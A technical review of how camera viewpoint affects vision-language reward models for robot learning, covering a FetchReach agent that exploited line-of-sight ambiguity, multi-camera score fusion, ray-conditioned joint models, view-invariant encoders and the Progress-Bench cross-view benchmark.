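*RoboCLIP* (2023) is indirectly relevant. Its method rewards a robot for how well a video of its attempt matches a text description or a demonstration. The paper warns that text descriptions can work only where the scene looks like the pretrained model's training data, and in a simulated kitchen it used demonstration videos instead. The paper predates the current generation of models.

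Real photographs, for their part, don't guarantee a useful zero-shot reward even from a recent model. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained physical robots to imitate demonstrations and used progress scores to decide how much each part of the data should count. They compared this with ordinary imitation, in 60 trials per task:

| Task | Ordinary imitation | Weighted by zero-shot Qwen3-VL | Weighted by their trained reward model |
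|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe in bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can on cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Tissue out of box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

Although the images were fully realistic, using the zero-shot scores cut success on the drawer task by more than half, while greatly raising it on the tissue task. The trained model helped on all four tasks. The robot did not learn by trial and error, and the camera did not change, so the experiment did not test the effect of viewpoint. The results suggest that making a simulator look real would not fix a good part of the problem with zero-shot rewards.

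### A gripper that only looks close

The 2023 CLIP work left open whether its rewards would stay reliable when an agent optimized hard for them. Three Stanford students studied that question in a 2025 final project for CS224R, a deep reinforcement learning course. Their numbers need more caution than those of a full study because the project centres on one robot task and has few training runs. But it is one of the few cases where someone trained an agent on a vision-language reward and then looked at where the agent went relative to the camera.

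FetchReach is a very simple robot task in which a simulated arm has to bring its gripper to a red sphere. The arm succeeds if the gripper ends within 0.05 simulator length units of the sphere. The students replaced the usual reward with a number that Gemma-3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, generated from a picture of the scene. The reward is zero-shot, though the prompt also included example pictures with their rewards.

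They first tested the scorer without training an agent. The correlation between the score and true closeness was 0.6 when they moved the gripper in a plane parallel to the image, and 0.1 for random positions. It was −0.2 when they moved the gripper towards or away from the camera, which shows the line-of-sight problem in an actual model.

Then they trained the agent for roughly 35 hours and tested it on 100 random target positions. More than 80% of the final gripper positions lay in a narrow corridor running from the camera through the sphere. The agent had learned to move the gripper into line with the target, where it looked close from the camera, and keep it there. It completed the task 7% of the time.

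Some details of the write-up are unreliable. The students give the success rate as 0% in one place. They also report correlations between the gripper's final offsets from the target along the three axes, with 0.90 between x and y, 0.39 between x and z, and −0.49 between y and z. These can't all be right, because offsets as strongly correlated as x and y can't have such opposite correlations with z. A minus sign is probably missing before the 0.39. With it restored, the corridor slopes, as it should if the camera looks down at the table from a corner.

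The students blame the model's weak spatial reasoning, but their prompt suggests a simpler cause. As printed in the appendix, it asks for the negative distance *in pixels* between the gripper and the sphere. A gripper anywhere on the camera's line of sight to the sphere is about zero pixels away from it, so a model that measured perfectly would have given that position the top reward. The prompt adds that if the sphere is not visible, the gripper must be hiding it and is likely to be close. An agent that covers the sphere from far away can therefore be rewarded as if it were close. I think the experiment shows that an agent will find the direction in which a camera can't show distance. It shows much less about whether Gemma-3 can judge depth, because the students didn't ask it to.

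The same trick can fool people. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents trained from human comparisons of short video clips. A robot that was meant to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The human judges knew what a grasp was, but the single view gave them too little depth information. The team added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate, so in that case a change in rendering fixed a problem caused by viewpoint.

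Baumli and colleagues, by contrast, looked for a point where the true reward fell while the model's reward kept rising, and did not see one within their training budget. Their agent saw the simulated home from a first-person view and received a reward of 1 when CLIP's probability for the goal passed a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Any of these differences might explain the better result. The agent might also have learned to exploit the reward with more training.

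### More than one camera as a defence

As a defence, the students changed the camera during training. They call this randomisation, but they simply used a front view in half of the parallel copies of the simulation and a side view in the other half. Task completion rose from 7% to 41%, and 95% of the attempts ended within 0.12 units of the sphere. The corridor disappeared from the plot of final positions.

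A second camera helps because a single camera cannot show a gap along its line of sight. If we ignore changes in apparent size, a gripper at distance $L$ from the sphere, in a direction at angle $\varphi$ to the camera's line of sight, appears to be $L \sin \varphi$ away from it. With a front and a side camera at right angles, a 20 cm gap towards the front camera looks like 0 cm from the front and 20 cm from the side. An agent that cannot tell which camera is scoring it learns from the average, 10 cm, which falls to zero only when the gripper reaches the sphere.

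The average still penalises errors towards one camera half as much as vertical errors, because a vertical gap is visible from both cameras, while a gap towards one camera is visible only from the other. If the cameras were only 10 degrees apart, a 20 cm gap along one camera's line of sight would look like 3.5 cm from the other, and the average would be 1.7 cm. That would be hard to detect in a noisy score, so small random shifts around one camera position would help much less than a quarter-turn between cameras.

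The argument also assumes that the agent does not know which camera is in use. In the standard version of FetchReach, the policy receives coordinates, not images, so it cannot tell. A policy that acts on images from the same camera that scores it could learn a separate trick for each viewpoint. As far as I can see, nobody has tested this for vision-language rewards, although many physical robots normally use one camera for both purposes.

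The students did not train an agent on the front view alone or on the side view alone, so the gain could come from better camera positions rather than from the mixture, although the geometry predicts a corridor for any single camera. Still, 59% of the attempts failed, perhaps partly because the scorer is inaccurate in general. Its correlation with true closeness was only 0.6 even in the most favourable plane.

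They describe the fix as specific to this environment and think it would be easy to construct others where the agent can still cheat. Grasping is a likely example, because closed fingers hide the contact with the object from both the front and the side. A loose grip may therefore look firm in both views and still be rewarded when they are mixed. Reaching for a sphere in open space is close to the best case for the fix, since each view leaves out only one direction, which the other view shows.

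### Why scoring recorded clips would not have caught this

In most tests of reward models, researchers score collected images or clips offline and compare the scores with the truth. Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023), in *FoMo rewards*, tested a zero-shot reward this way on a simulated tabletop. They made wrong attempts from a correct one by reversing the video, repeating a single frame, or substituting an attempt at another task. The wrong attempts received lower rewards. The researchers left training a policy for later work. But people chose these wrong attempts, and nobody would have thought to include a gripper hovering half-way along the camera's line of sight unless they already suspected the trick.

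Some invented numbers show how much an average can hide. Suppose a test has 1,000 images, and the scorer is off by 0.02 on 990 of them. On the other 10 the gripper is lined up in front of the target, true progress is 0.30, and the score is 0.95. The mean absolute error is

$$\frac{990 \times 0.02 + 10 \times 0.65}{1000} \approx 0.026,$$

which would look excellent in any table. An agent that trains on the score looks for the highest reward it can reach, finds those ten states (they are easier to reach than the true goal), and stays there. The error where it spends its time is 0.65, about 25 times the average. And if the test images came from demonstrations in which people drove the gripper straight to the target, the ten images might not be in the test at all.

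Even in the CLIP work on kneeling, the offline measure and the training results gave different pictures. Rocamonde and colleagues labelled images as kneeling or not kneeling and computed a distance between CLIP's reward and those labels. For a goal of this kind the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the label, so that 0 means perfect agreement. As the models grew, $D$ improved smoothly. Success after training went 0%, 0%, 0%, 100%. They note that it is hard to predict where the jump will come. The correlation also depends on which images go into it, and theirs came from the training run that earned the highest CLIP reward with their largest model. States that another agent would have found may be missing.

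An agent can fail to learn even when the scorer ranks the goal first. The Stanford students also tried CLIP on a small grid puzzle in which a red triangle has to reach a green square. CLIP gave the finished state the highest score, but the other positions all scored between about 0.53 and 0.58, and the agent behaved at random. The reward in the plain MountainCar had a similar fault. Its maximum was in roughly the right place, but the slope leading up to it was poor.

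Training experiments are also an imperfect test of a reward. An agent may do well only because it never reached a state that the scorer would have rated wrongly, or badly because of the learning algorithm. The students found that training on vision-language rewards took 20 to 50 times as long as training on ordinary ones, which keeps the experiments small and rules out trying dozens of cameras with several runs each.

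A less demanding test between the two is to train one agent, save the final state of each attempt, and score those states again from a camera not used in training. In the gripper task, a single side view would have shown the gap.

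## Scoring the same robot state from several cameras

Scoring a recorded attempt again from another camera needs no new policy and changes only the picture. Any difference between the scores for the same instant therefore comes from the camera, though this comparison alone can't show how the camera distorted the score.

Tu and colleagues ran an extensive version of this test in ManiSkill, a simulator with ready-made tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to pick up a cube (PickCube), push a cube to a target (PushCube), stack one cube on another (StackCube) or insert a peg sideways into a hole (PegInsertionSide). They recorded 600 attempts per task and kept 120 for testing. They took each frame's true progress from the simulator's stored state. Failed attempts, a fifth of the total, had no progress labels, so the errors below cover only successes and attempts that recovered from a mistake.

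They scored the test attempts from 17 cameras. One was a fixed reference camera, and the other 16 formed four groups of four. The first group stood within the range of directions the training cameras covered, up to 90 degrees to either side of a central direction. The "edge" and "far" groups stood between 1 and 61 degrees outside that range. The last group had a narrower field of view, 26 to 32 degrees.

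Tu and colleagues started with Robometer, the 4-billion-parameter trained reward model. They tested it as released and then trained it further on each task, so none of the scorers in this study is zero-shot.

### One camera at a time

The released Robometer model had a mean absolute error between 0.155 and 0.302, depending on the task and the camera group. If true progress were spread evenly from 0 to 1, predicting 0.5 for every image would give an error of 0.25. The released model probably did no better than that on StackCube, where its errors ranged from 0.284 to 0.302. This comparison is rough because progress in these clips also has flat stretches.

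The second step was fine-tuning on images from the task itself. The team used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. The fine-tuned model's error depended on the task as well as the camera:

| Task | Released, familiar directions | Released, far directions | Fine-tuned, familiar directions | Fine-tuned, far directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
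| PickCube | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.107 | 0.099 |
| PushCube | 0.242 | 0.262 | 0.074 | 0.163 |
| StackCube | 0.284 | 0.295 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| PegInsertionSide | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.112 |

Fine-tuning cut the error everywhere, but on PushCube and PegInsertionSide the error roughly doubled when the camera moved far outside the training range. On PickCube and StackCube it did not rise, but it was already 0.10 or more when the camera was within that range.

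Lost depth doesn't explain the doubling well. The training cameras covered a half-circle, so each far camera has a training direction directly across the table from it. Both look along the same horizontal line, so a push that is barely visible from one is just as hard to see from the other. But a push that moves the cube up the image from one side moves it down the image from the opposite side, so a model that had learned which way the cube should move across the image would score the push wrongly.

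Lifting moves an object up the image whichever side the camera is on, which may be why the two tasks built around a lift held steady. A narrower lens does not reverse the direction of motion in the image, and with it the error on PushCube and PegInsertionSide stayed at 0.074 and 0.052. This explanation fits the numbers but is only a guess. The arm may also hide more of the scene from behind, and Tu and colleagues did not separate the effects of reversed motion and occlusion.

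The far-camera figures also make the models look slightly better than they are. The researchers chose which saved version of each model to test by its error on validation attempts, using cameras that included the edge and far groups. They left out only the narrow-lens group.

### Averaging the cameras' scores

Averaging the scores from several cameras (late fusion) to compensate for a bad one can produce a much worse reward than using one good camera. Tu and colleagues tested this with the released Robometer on 30 PickCube attempts and five cameras. The best camera's scores had a correlation of 0.788. Averaging them with the worst camera's scores lowered the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five cameras gave 0.501.

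The arithmetic of an average shows how this can happen. Let the two cameras' scores have correlations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ with true progress, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and correlation $q$ with each other. The correlation of their average with true progress is

$$\rho_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\rho_1\sigma_1 + \rho_2\sigma_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2q\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}}.$$

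If the worst camera's scores were noise with the same spread as the best camera's ($\rho_2 = 0$, $q = 0$), the average would have a correlation of $0.788/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.56$. The measured correlation is only 0.434, so the worst camera's scores probably either varied more than the best camera's (by a factor of about 1.5, if they were noise) or were somewhat negatively correlated with progress. An average gives the most influence to the camera whose scores vary most, whether or not that variation reflects progress.

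Weighting the cameras by how much of the scene each one sees does not reliably help. On PegInsertionSide, visibility weights gave a correlation of 0.646, against 0.743 for equal weights. A camera can have a clear view from an angle that the model scores badly. The 0.788 comes from the best of five cameras, chosen after the results were known, and a laboratory without progress labels would not know which camera to keep.

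After fine-tuning, late fusion did less damage, but it still gave uneven results. Here each far camera is averaged with the fixed reference camera:

| Task | Far camera alone | Average with the reference camera | Lowest possible error of the reference camera alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.106 |
| PushCube | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.061 |
| StackCube | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.150 |
| PegInsertionSide | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.045 |

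The last column is a calculated lower limit on the reference camera's error, which the paper doesn't report separately. The error of an average can't exceed the average of the errors. On StackCube, the averaged score has an error of 0.143 and the far camera has an error of 0.135, so the reference camera's error must be at least 0.150. Each of the four camera groups gives such a limit, and the table shows the highest.

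On StackCube, the four limits agree to within 0.0001, which suggests that the true error is close to them. That would require both cameras to be wrong in the same direction at nearly every moment, so averaging would have had almost no opposing errors to cancel.

On PushCube, averaging cut the error from 0.163 to 0.111, but the reference camera alone may have done better. If its own error was near 0.061, dropping the far camera would have left a little over half the error that averaging did.

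Some teams have nonetheless found it useful to average scores across cameras. Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube with a zero-shot reward from a frozen image-text model made by Meta. They split the task into approaching, aligning and grasping, and wrote a sentence for each stage. At every step, they scored the images from six fixed cameras against the current stage's sentence and used the mean score as the reward. On a single frame, the six scores differed substantially. The full system succeeded in about 98% of 1,000 test attempts.

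The evidence for using six cameras is weaker than that figure suggests. In the two attempts that Ateş and colleagues plotted, the mean score across six cameras was smoother than the score from one wide-angle camera, but an average of six noisy scores is smoother whether or not it is more accurate. They also trained agents with one sentence for the whole task instead of three, and these agents failed to learn the randomized task with either six cameras or one. This shows how much the three sentences mattered, but not whether the extra cameras helped.

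*Grounded World Model* (2026) reports a clearer success. It renders each candidate action as a camera would see it and scores the image against the instruction. Scores from one of the two cameras led to a wrong choice of object. Averaging the two cameras' scores corrected the mistake, and all 70 choices were right.

Late fusion suits choosing between candidates better than tracking progress, because every candidate is scored from the same two cameras and constant offsets cancel. Suppose the weaker camera scores the wrong object 0.02 higher and the stronger one scores the right object 0.10 higher (invented numbers). The average score is then 0.04 higher for the right object. Averaging picks the wrong object only when the weaker camera's margin for it is larger than the stronger camera's margin for the right one.

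### Telling the model where the camera is

A fine-tuned model that sees only images has to infer the camera's position from the way things look. Tu and colleagues supply it instead, as the line in space that runs from the camera through the centre of each visual token. Six numbers, the line's Plücker coordinates, describe it:

$$\mathbf{r} = (\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{m}), \qquad \mathbf{m} = \mathbf{o} \times \mathbf{d},$$

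where $\mathbf{o}$ is the position of the camera, $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction of the line (a vector of length 1) and $\times$ is the cross product.

The moment $\mathbf{m}$ distinguishes the line from others with the same direction, and its length is the line's distance from the origin. For a camera pointing straight ahead from 1 m behind the origin and 20 cm to the right, the moment has length 0.2.

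The angle between rays also indicates the focal length of the lens. In the earlier example of the 12-pixel-wide cube, the rays of neighbouring tokens near the centre of the picture are about 6.1 degrees apart with the 300-pixel focal length and 4.1 degrees with the 450-pixel one.

The rays enter the model in two places. A small network turns each ray's six numbers into a vector and adds it to the visual token. The network's output starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as released when training begins.

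The other place is the attention mechanism, through which tokens exchange information. Each token produces a query and a key, and the product of one token's query with another's key sets how much information passes between them. In three of the model's 36 layers, Tu and colleagues add a term computed from the rays to both. At first, the part of the product that depends only on the rays is proportional to

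$$\mathcal{R}(\mathbf{r}_i, \mathbf{r}_j) = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{m}_j + \mathbf{m}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j.$$

This quantity is zero when the two lines meet or run parallel. If a front camera and a side camera are at right angles and the side camera's ray passes 10 cm above the front camera's, $\mathcal{R}$ has size 0.1 (in metres), and the two tokens can't have the same point at their centres. If $\mathcal{R}$ is zero, the tokens may still show different points, because something could block one camera's view. Training can reshape the term, so the finished model may not keep this exact geometry. The matching is also coarse, since with a 300-pixel focal length one token covers about 11 cm at a distance of 1 m.

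Tu and colleagues tested whether rays help with a single camera on PickCube, using only the added-vector route. The error fell by 27% from familiar directions, 15% from the edge group, 14% from the far group, and 21% with the narrower lens (from 0.117 to 0.092). The gain was no larger outside the training range than inside it, so the rays improved the scorer in general, not especially at unfamiliar angles. The spread of scores between cameras also fell, from 0.041–0.057 to 0.034–0.048. Because the error fell too, the better agreement can't be merely the result of the model flattening all its scores.

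### Letting two views inform each other

Geometry can't reveal a cube hidden behind the arm, so the remaining step is to process images from two cameras together. Late fusion, which scores each image separately and then combines the scores, discards information that only the pair contains. Suppose three states are equally likely, and the stack is finished in X but unfinished in Y and Z. Camera A can't distinguish X from Y, and camera B can't distinguish X from Z. When the true state is X, the best score from each camera alone is 0.5, so their average is also 0.5. A model that has both images can rule out Y and Z and give a score of 1.

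Tu and colleagues put the two cameras' frames into one sequence, alternating A and B at each instant. A progress token follows each frame, and the model computes its score from that token. Robometer's usual attention rule lets a token use only what comes before it in the sequence. That rule suits a single camera, but with two cameras, B's frame can use A's frame from the same instant but not the reverse.

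The first change, synchronous block attention, groups all the tokens from one instant into a block. Tokens from both cameras can attend to each other within the block and to earlier blocks, but not to later ones. The second change stops a frame from attending to its own progress token, which summarizes that frame, so the only summary it can use from the same instant comes from the other camera. The final score comes from the last camera's progress token, and the order of the cameras can still affect the result. Neither change adds weights to the model.

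The joint model with both rays and block attention had an error of 0.028 to 0.047 across all tasks and camera groups, 41% to 69% lower than late fusion of the fine-tuned single-camera models. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable at the start and end of a task because the score can only range from 0.05 to 0.95. The joint model's ordering scores were also better, except in two of the four PegInsertionSide groups, where the two methods tied.

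Most of this gain came from joint processing, and little from the rays. On PickCube's far cameras, the published errors trace the steps:

| Model | Error, far cameras |
|---|---|
| Late fusion of single-camera scores | 0.101 |
| Both cameras in one sequence, ordinary attention, no rays | 0.049 |
| Block attention with the blocked path, no rays | 0.037 |
| The same with rays | 0.034 |

About 77% of the total drop came with the first step, 18% with the second and 5% with the rays. The first step also replaces training on single views with training on pairs, and the second also doubles training from 12,000 to 24,000 steps, so these percentages may partly reflect those changes.

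Adding rays by the first route alone made the joint model slightly worse (0.040) than using no rays. The attention route alone gave 0.035. Each version was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. A plausible reason for the small effect is that a second view already supplies much of the depth information that rays help recover from a single view.

The three-camera model in *Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* likewise beat the single views on every action, although the head camera was the best single view overall.

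### The same comparison on a physical robot

Tu and colleagues repeated the test on a Franka Panda arm with a fixed outside camera and a wrist camera. The three tasks were putting a cup on the plate of the same colour (50 demonstrations), picking up a cup (51) and stacking cups (200). They had no stored state from which to calculate true progress, so they assumed that progress rises evenly with time and reaches 1 at 95% of the clip's length.

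A model could fit such labels by counting frames. To prevent this, the team also played clips backwards, froze them part-way or jumped back a few frames and resumed, and adjusted the labels to match the frames on display. They tested on 8, 8 and 30 demonstrations, each in a normal, a reversed, a frozen and an interrupted version:

| Scorer | Mean absolute error | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|
| Released Robometer, two cameras averaged | 0.160 | 0.680 |
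| Fine-tuned, fixed camera | 0.104 | 0.849 |
| Fine-tuned, wrist camera | 0.107 | 0.844 |
| Fine-tuned, two cameras averaged | 0.103 | 0.869 |
| Joint model with rays | 0.081 | 0.892 |

Late fusion did not increase the error here, but it hardly reduced it either. The joint model reduced it by about 21%, compared with 41% to 69% in simulation. Noisy labels may explain part of the difference. For example, when a demonstrator pauses for two seconds, the label keeps rising even though the task has not progressed.

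The researchers acknowledge several limits. Every comparison rests on a single training run. Their 95% intervals for the simulated tasks come from resampling the test attempts, so they don't include variation between training runs. The cameras need calibration, and nobody has measured the effect of calibration errors. It could be substantial, since a camera pointing 2 degrees away from its recorded direction misplaces a ray by 3.5 cm at a distance of 1 m, nearly the width of a 4 cm cube.

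Each task also needs its own adapted model, which takes about 3.6 hours on one graphics card. The physical demonstrations contain no failures, and the team did not train a policy on the scores.

### Training the camera out of the score

Another approach is to train a model to ignore the camera's viewpoint. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first plotted ordinary CLIP embeddings for images of five simulated tasks from three viewpoints. The embeddings grouped by viewpoint, but a useful reward would need them to group by task.

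Their remedy needs only 500 images of simulated scenes, with each scene rendered from several viewpoints. Two copies of CLIP's image encoder process every image, one producing a scene code and the other a view code. A third network tries to rebuild an image from the scene code of one picture and the view code of another. If the first picture shows a red button from the left and the second shows a drawer from above, the rebuilt image should show the button from above. This works only if the scene code captures what is in the scene and the view code captures where the camera is. Additional training terms pull together the scene codes of the same scene from different viewpoints and keep the codes close to the matching task sentences. The reward uses only the scene encoder.

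To test the result, Zhou and colleagues replayed a successful attempt and switched the camera at random every five steps. The zero-shot CLIP score jumped when the camera switched, while the score from the fine-tuned encoder kept tracking task progress. The camera effect is easy to see in this test because switching cameras doesn't change the robot's progress. But they report the result as a plotted curve, without a number for the error, and ViT-B/32 is one of the smaller CLIP models. The jumps may be smaller with a newer zero-shot scorer.

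They also trained policies from three camera positions on two tasks, pressing a button and opening a drawer, and all reached high success rates. The agents also received the simulator's reward for finishing the task. Without matching runs on unmodified CLIP scores from the same three positions, it is hard to know how much the fine-tuning contributed.

Training the encoder to give different views similar codes also has a drawback that the camera-switching test can't detect. If one view shows the cube in the cup and another shows only the side of the cup, the training term pushes the encoder to give both views the same code. The encoder can do this by guessing where the cube is in the second view or by leaving the cube's location out of the code for the first. Tu and colleagues' implementation supports a similar agreement term, but they left it off in the two-camera runs.

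Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, separate the task from its appearance in another way. Their system, DiTaR, first learns to compress short video clips given the task sentence, so the compressed code mostly needs to hold what the sentence leaves out. They then freeze the compressor, remove the sentence and train a second code to supply what is now missing. Another network predicts this second code from the preceding frames and the sentence. The reward is the change over four frames in how well the prediction matches what happened, so any constant a camera added to the match would cancel.

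Neither DiTaR nor the three systems that Li and colleagues compared it with are zero-shot. Of these, ReWiND is the closest to the trained reward models above. It learns to predict progress from demonstration videos, some of them altered in time. When Li and colleagues scored the same ManiSkill attempts from a second camera, DiTaR's reward changed by 3.2% and ReWiND's by 18.5%.

They also simulated turning the camera sideways by 4 to 32 degrees. ReWiND's reward changed 3.8 times as much as DiTaR's at 4 degrees, 10.7 times at 24 degrees and 6.6 times at 32 degrees. At the two largest angles, DiTaR's reward changed less than ReWiND's in every video. Turning a camera in place shifts the scene across the image but can't reveal anything hidden behind the arm, so the second camera is the harder test.

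DiTaR's training data gave it an advantage in this comparison that is unrelated to its design. About 95% of its training clips came from three large collections of real robot videos, filmed from head-mounted and external cameras, while ReWiND learned from expert videos of the test tasks. Varied training cameras might have helped ReWiND as well.

Percentage changes in a reward are also hard to interpret because they depend on where zero is on the reward scale. An increase from 0.50 to 0.55 is a 10% change, but if every reward were 0.5 higher, the same increase would be a 5% change.

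A fairer comparison is with how much the same reward changes when the events themselves are wrong, which Li and colleagues also measured. On clips from MetaWorld, another simulator, turning the camera by 8 degrees changed DiTaR's reward by 28.3%, about as much as cutting the video into chunks and shuffling them, which lowered it by 28.9%. On real robot videos the two figures were 4.3% and 7.0%. DiTaR's reward changed less than those of its three competitors in all of these camera tests.

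## Benchmarks that compare a demonstration with a view from another camera

A laboratory may film its demonstrations with one camera and later film the robot with another. A model that judges progress by comparing the two then has to recognise the same state in images that look different. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Progress-Bench, a benchmark for this problem. A vision-language model receives a demonstration of a real robot task and one more image, and must estimate how much of the task is complete in that image.

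### How a question is made

The recordings come from RoboMind, a collection of attempts in which people steered the robots. Zhang and colleagues divide each recording into steps and take a key frame at each boundary, so a task with four steps has key frames at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. They then pick another frame from the same recording and label it by interpolation:

$$p^* = p_j + \delta\,(p_{j+1} - p_j),$$

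where $p_j$ and $p_{j+1}$ are the percentages of the key frames on either side and $\delta$ is how far the frame lies between them. A frame 40% of the way through the third of four steps gets 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 60%. The model sees the key frames with their percentages and returns a percentage for the new frame, or "N/A" if the frame doesn't belong to the demonstrated task.

These labels are approximate because every step counts the same however long it lasts, and progress within a step is assumed to be steady. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 random recordings by hand and found 86 fully smooth, with small jumps in the rest. But even in a smooth recording of a grasp, the gripper can spend most of the time approaching the object and close only at the very end.

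In the same-view questions, the new frame comes from the same camera and the same attempt as the demonstration, so a model could answer by finding the two most similar key frames and guessing a value between them, without understanding the task. In the cross-view questions, the frame comes from a different camera, and that shortcut mostly fails. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same purpose for cross-view tests, which is to separate models that capture the state of the task from models that match similar pictures. Because the new frame is a single image, a model also can't estimate progress by counting frames.

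Progress-Bench is still easier than real use in one respect, because the demonstration and the question show the same attempt. In real use, the objects start in slightly different places and the robot moves differently from the demonstrator.

### The two sets contain different recordings

The benchmark has 3,325 questions from 240 recordings:

| Type of question | Recordings | Questions |
|---|---|---|
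| Picture demonstration, same camera | 40 | 546 |
| Picture demonstration, different camera | 100 | 1,413 |
| Written demonstration | 100 | 503 |
| Image and demonstration don't match (correct answer "N/A") | | 863 |

GPT-5's published average errors confirm that the same-view set is the smaller one, with 546 questions against 1,413 in the cross-view set. The error is 14.6 on same-view questions, 20.5 on cross-view questions and 18.9 on both together. Weighting the first two errors by these counts gives (546 × 14.6 + 1,413 × 20.5)/1,959 = 18.9, whereas swapping the counts would give 16.2.

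The two sets are therefore not matched item by item. Tu and colleagues scored the same instant from every camera, so any difference in score came from the camera. In Progress-Bench, the gap between the sets can also come from differences in the difficulty of the recordings. GPT-5-mini ordered the frames better when the camera was different. A change of camera should not help, so the cross-view recordings may be easier to order, or the improvement may be chance.

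All the models answered the same two sets of questions, so if one model's score drops far more than another's when the camera changes, the difficulty of the recordings is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Results from the same camera and a different one

The error in Progress-Bench is not an ordinary mean absolute error. Zhang and colleagues divide each miss by the largest miss possible for that question:

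$$\text{error} = \frac{|\hat{p} - g|}{\max(g,\ 1-g)},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted progress and $g$ the true progress. Missing by 10 points costs 20% when the task is half done and about 11% when it is 90% done. The divisor always lies between 0.5 and 1, so GPT-5's 14.6% corresponds to an average miss of somewhere between 7.3 and 14.6 points.

For comparison, a model that always answered 50% would have an error of $1 - \ln 2 \approx 30.7\%$ if true progress were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which is roughly the case here because the questions sample every step.

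Zhang and colleagues tested 14 general-purpose models and also trained their own, ProgressLM-3B, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The rank correlation below is Spearman's, computed within each recording, averaged, and multiplied by 100:

| Model | Error, same camera | Error, different camera | Rank correlation, same camera | Rank correlation, different camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
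| GPT-5-mini | 19.8 | 21.1 | 84.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.8 | 30.9 | 83.9 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 | 21.9 | 88.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.2 | 33.4 | 43.0 | 28.9 |
| ProgressLM-3B (trained) | 10.3 | 15.2 | 93.5 | 88.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores almost as well as GPT-5 when the camera is the same as in the demonstration, so a benchmark with only one camera would rate the two models as nearly equal. From a different camera, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's error is about the same as always answering 50%, and its rank correlation falls by 33 points.

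Model size does not explain how much correlation a model loses when the camera changes. Qwen3-VL-32B has less than half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-VL-72B but is a generation newer, and its correlation fell by only 10.5 points. The most extreme result came from Intern3.5-VL-14B, whose correlation went from 24.2 to −40.3, so it tended to rank later frames as earlier ones when they came from the other camera. All these zero-shot models date from 2025 or before, so current models may lose less.

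### When the order survives and the numbers do not

GPT-5's error rose by 40% while its rank correlation did not change. Rank correlation is computed separately for each clip, so it misses any shift or compression of all the scores in a clip, as with Model A in the earlier five-frame example. The new camera might have made every score too high by the same amount or pushed them all towards the middle. The published averages don't show which happened because they leave out the sign of each error.

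Some of the distortion probably has a simpler cause. Zhang and colleagues plotted each model's scores and found that those of most untrained models clustered at a few values, such as 0%, 100% or something near 50%. This clustering creates ties, and if a model gives every frame the same score, its rank correlation is undefined.

GPT-5's intact ordering is therefore most useful when one fixed camera films the robot throughout training, and less useful for success thresholds or for attempts filmed from several cameras. The result also depends on the same-view and cross-view sets, which contain unmatched recordings. If the cross-view recordings are easier to order by about 5 points, the amount GPT-5-mini gained, then the change of camera lowered GPT-5's score by about 5 points and the easier recordings hid the loss.

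### What two-stage prompting changed

Zhang and colleagues also tried a two-step prompt, which involves no training. The model first identifies the key frame closest to the image and explains the choice. It then compares the image with that key frame alone, classifies the image as coming before, near or after it, and gives a percentage.

The prompt mostly helped models that had lost the order:

| Model | Camera | Error, direct answer | Error, two stages | Rank correlation, direct answer | Rank correlation, two stages |
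|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | same | 14.6 | 14.2 | 89.4 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | different | 20.5 | 19.9 | 89.4 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | same | 16.8 | 21.8 | 83.9 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | different | 30.9 | 25.5 | 50.7 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | same | 15.9 | 18.5 | 88.3 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | different | 21.9 | 23.3 | 77.8 | 88.8 |

With the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-72B recovered most of its lost ordering accuracy, which suggests that it could match states across cameras but did not do so when asked directly for a number. The same prompt made it worse on views from the demonstration's own camera. Its gap in error between the two cameras narrowed from 14.1 to 3.7 points, but nearly half of that narrowing came from higher error on the demonstration's camera. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the prompt improved ordering from the other camera but increased the error, so it did not fix the model's calibration.

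### What training changed

ProgressLM-3B learned the two-stage procedure from about 45,000 examples, none of them from the benchmark's tasks. For the first 25,000, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was given the correct key frame and percentage and wrote the reasoning that leads to them. Reinforcement learning used the remaining 20,000, with a reward that weighted the correct key frame twice as heavily as the correct percentage.

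Training lowered the error by 18.9 points for the same camera and 18.2 points for a different one, so the gap between the cameras did not shrink (it went from 4.2 to 4.9 points). The gap in rank correlation did shrink, from 14.1 points before training to 4.7 after reinforcement learning, although it was 16.2 after the worked examples. Zhang and colleagues present the trained model as more robust to viewpoint. For ordering, it is more robust than the open models, but GPT-5 had no ordering gap.

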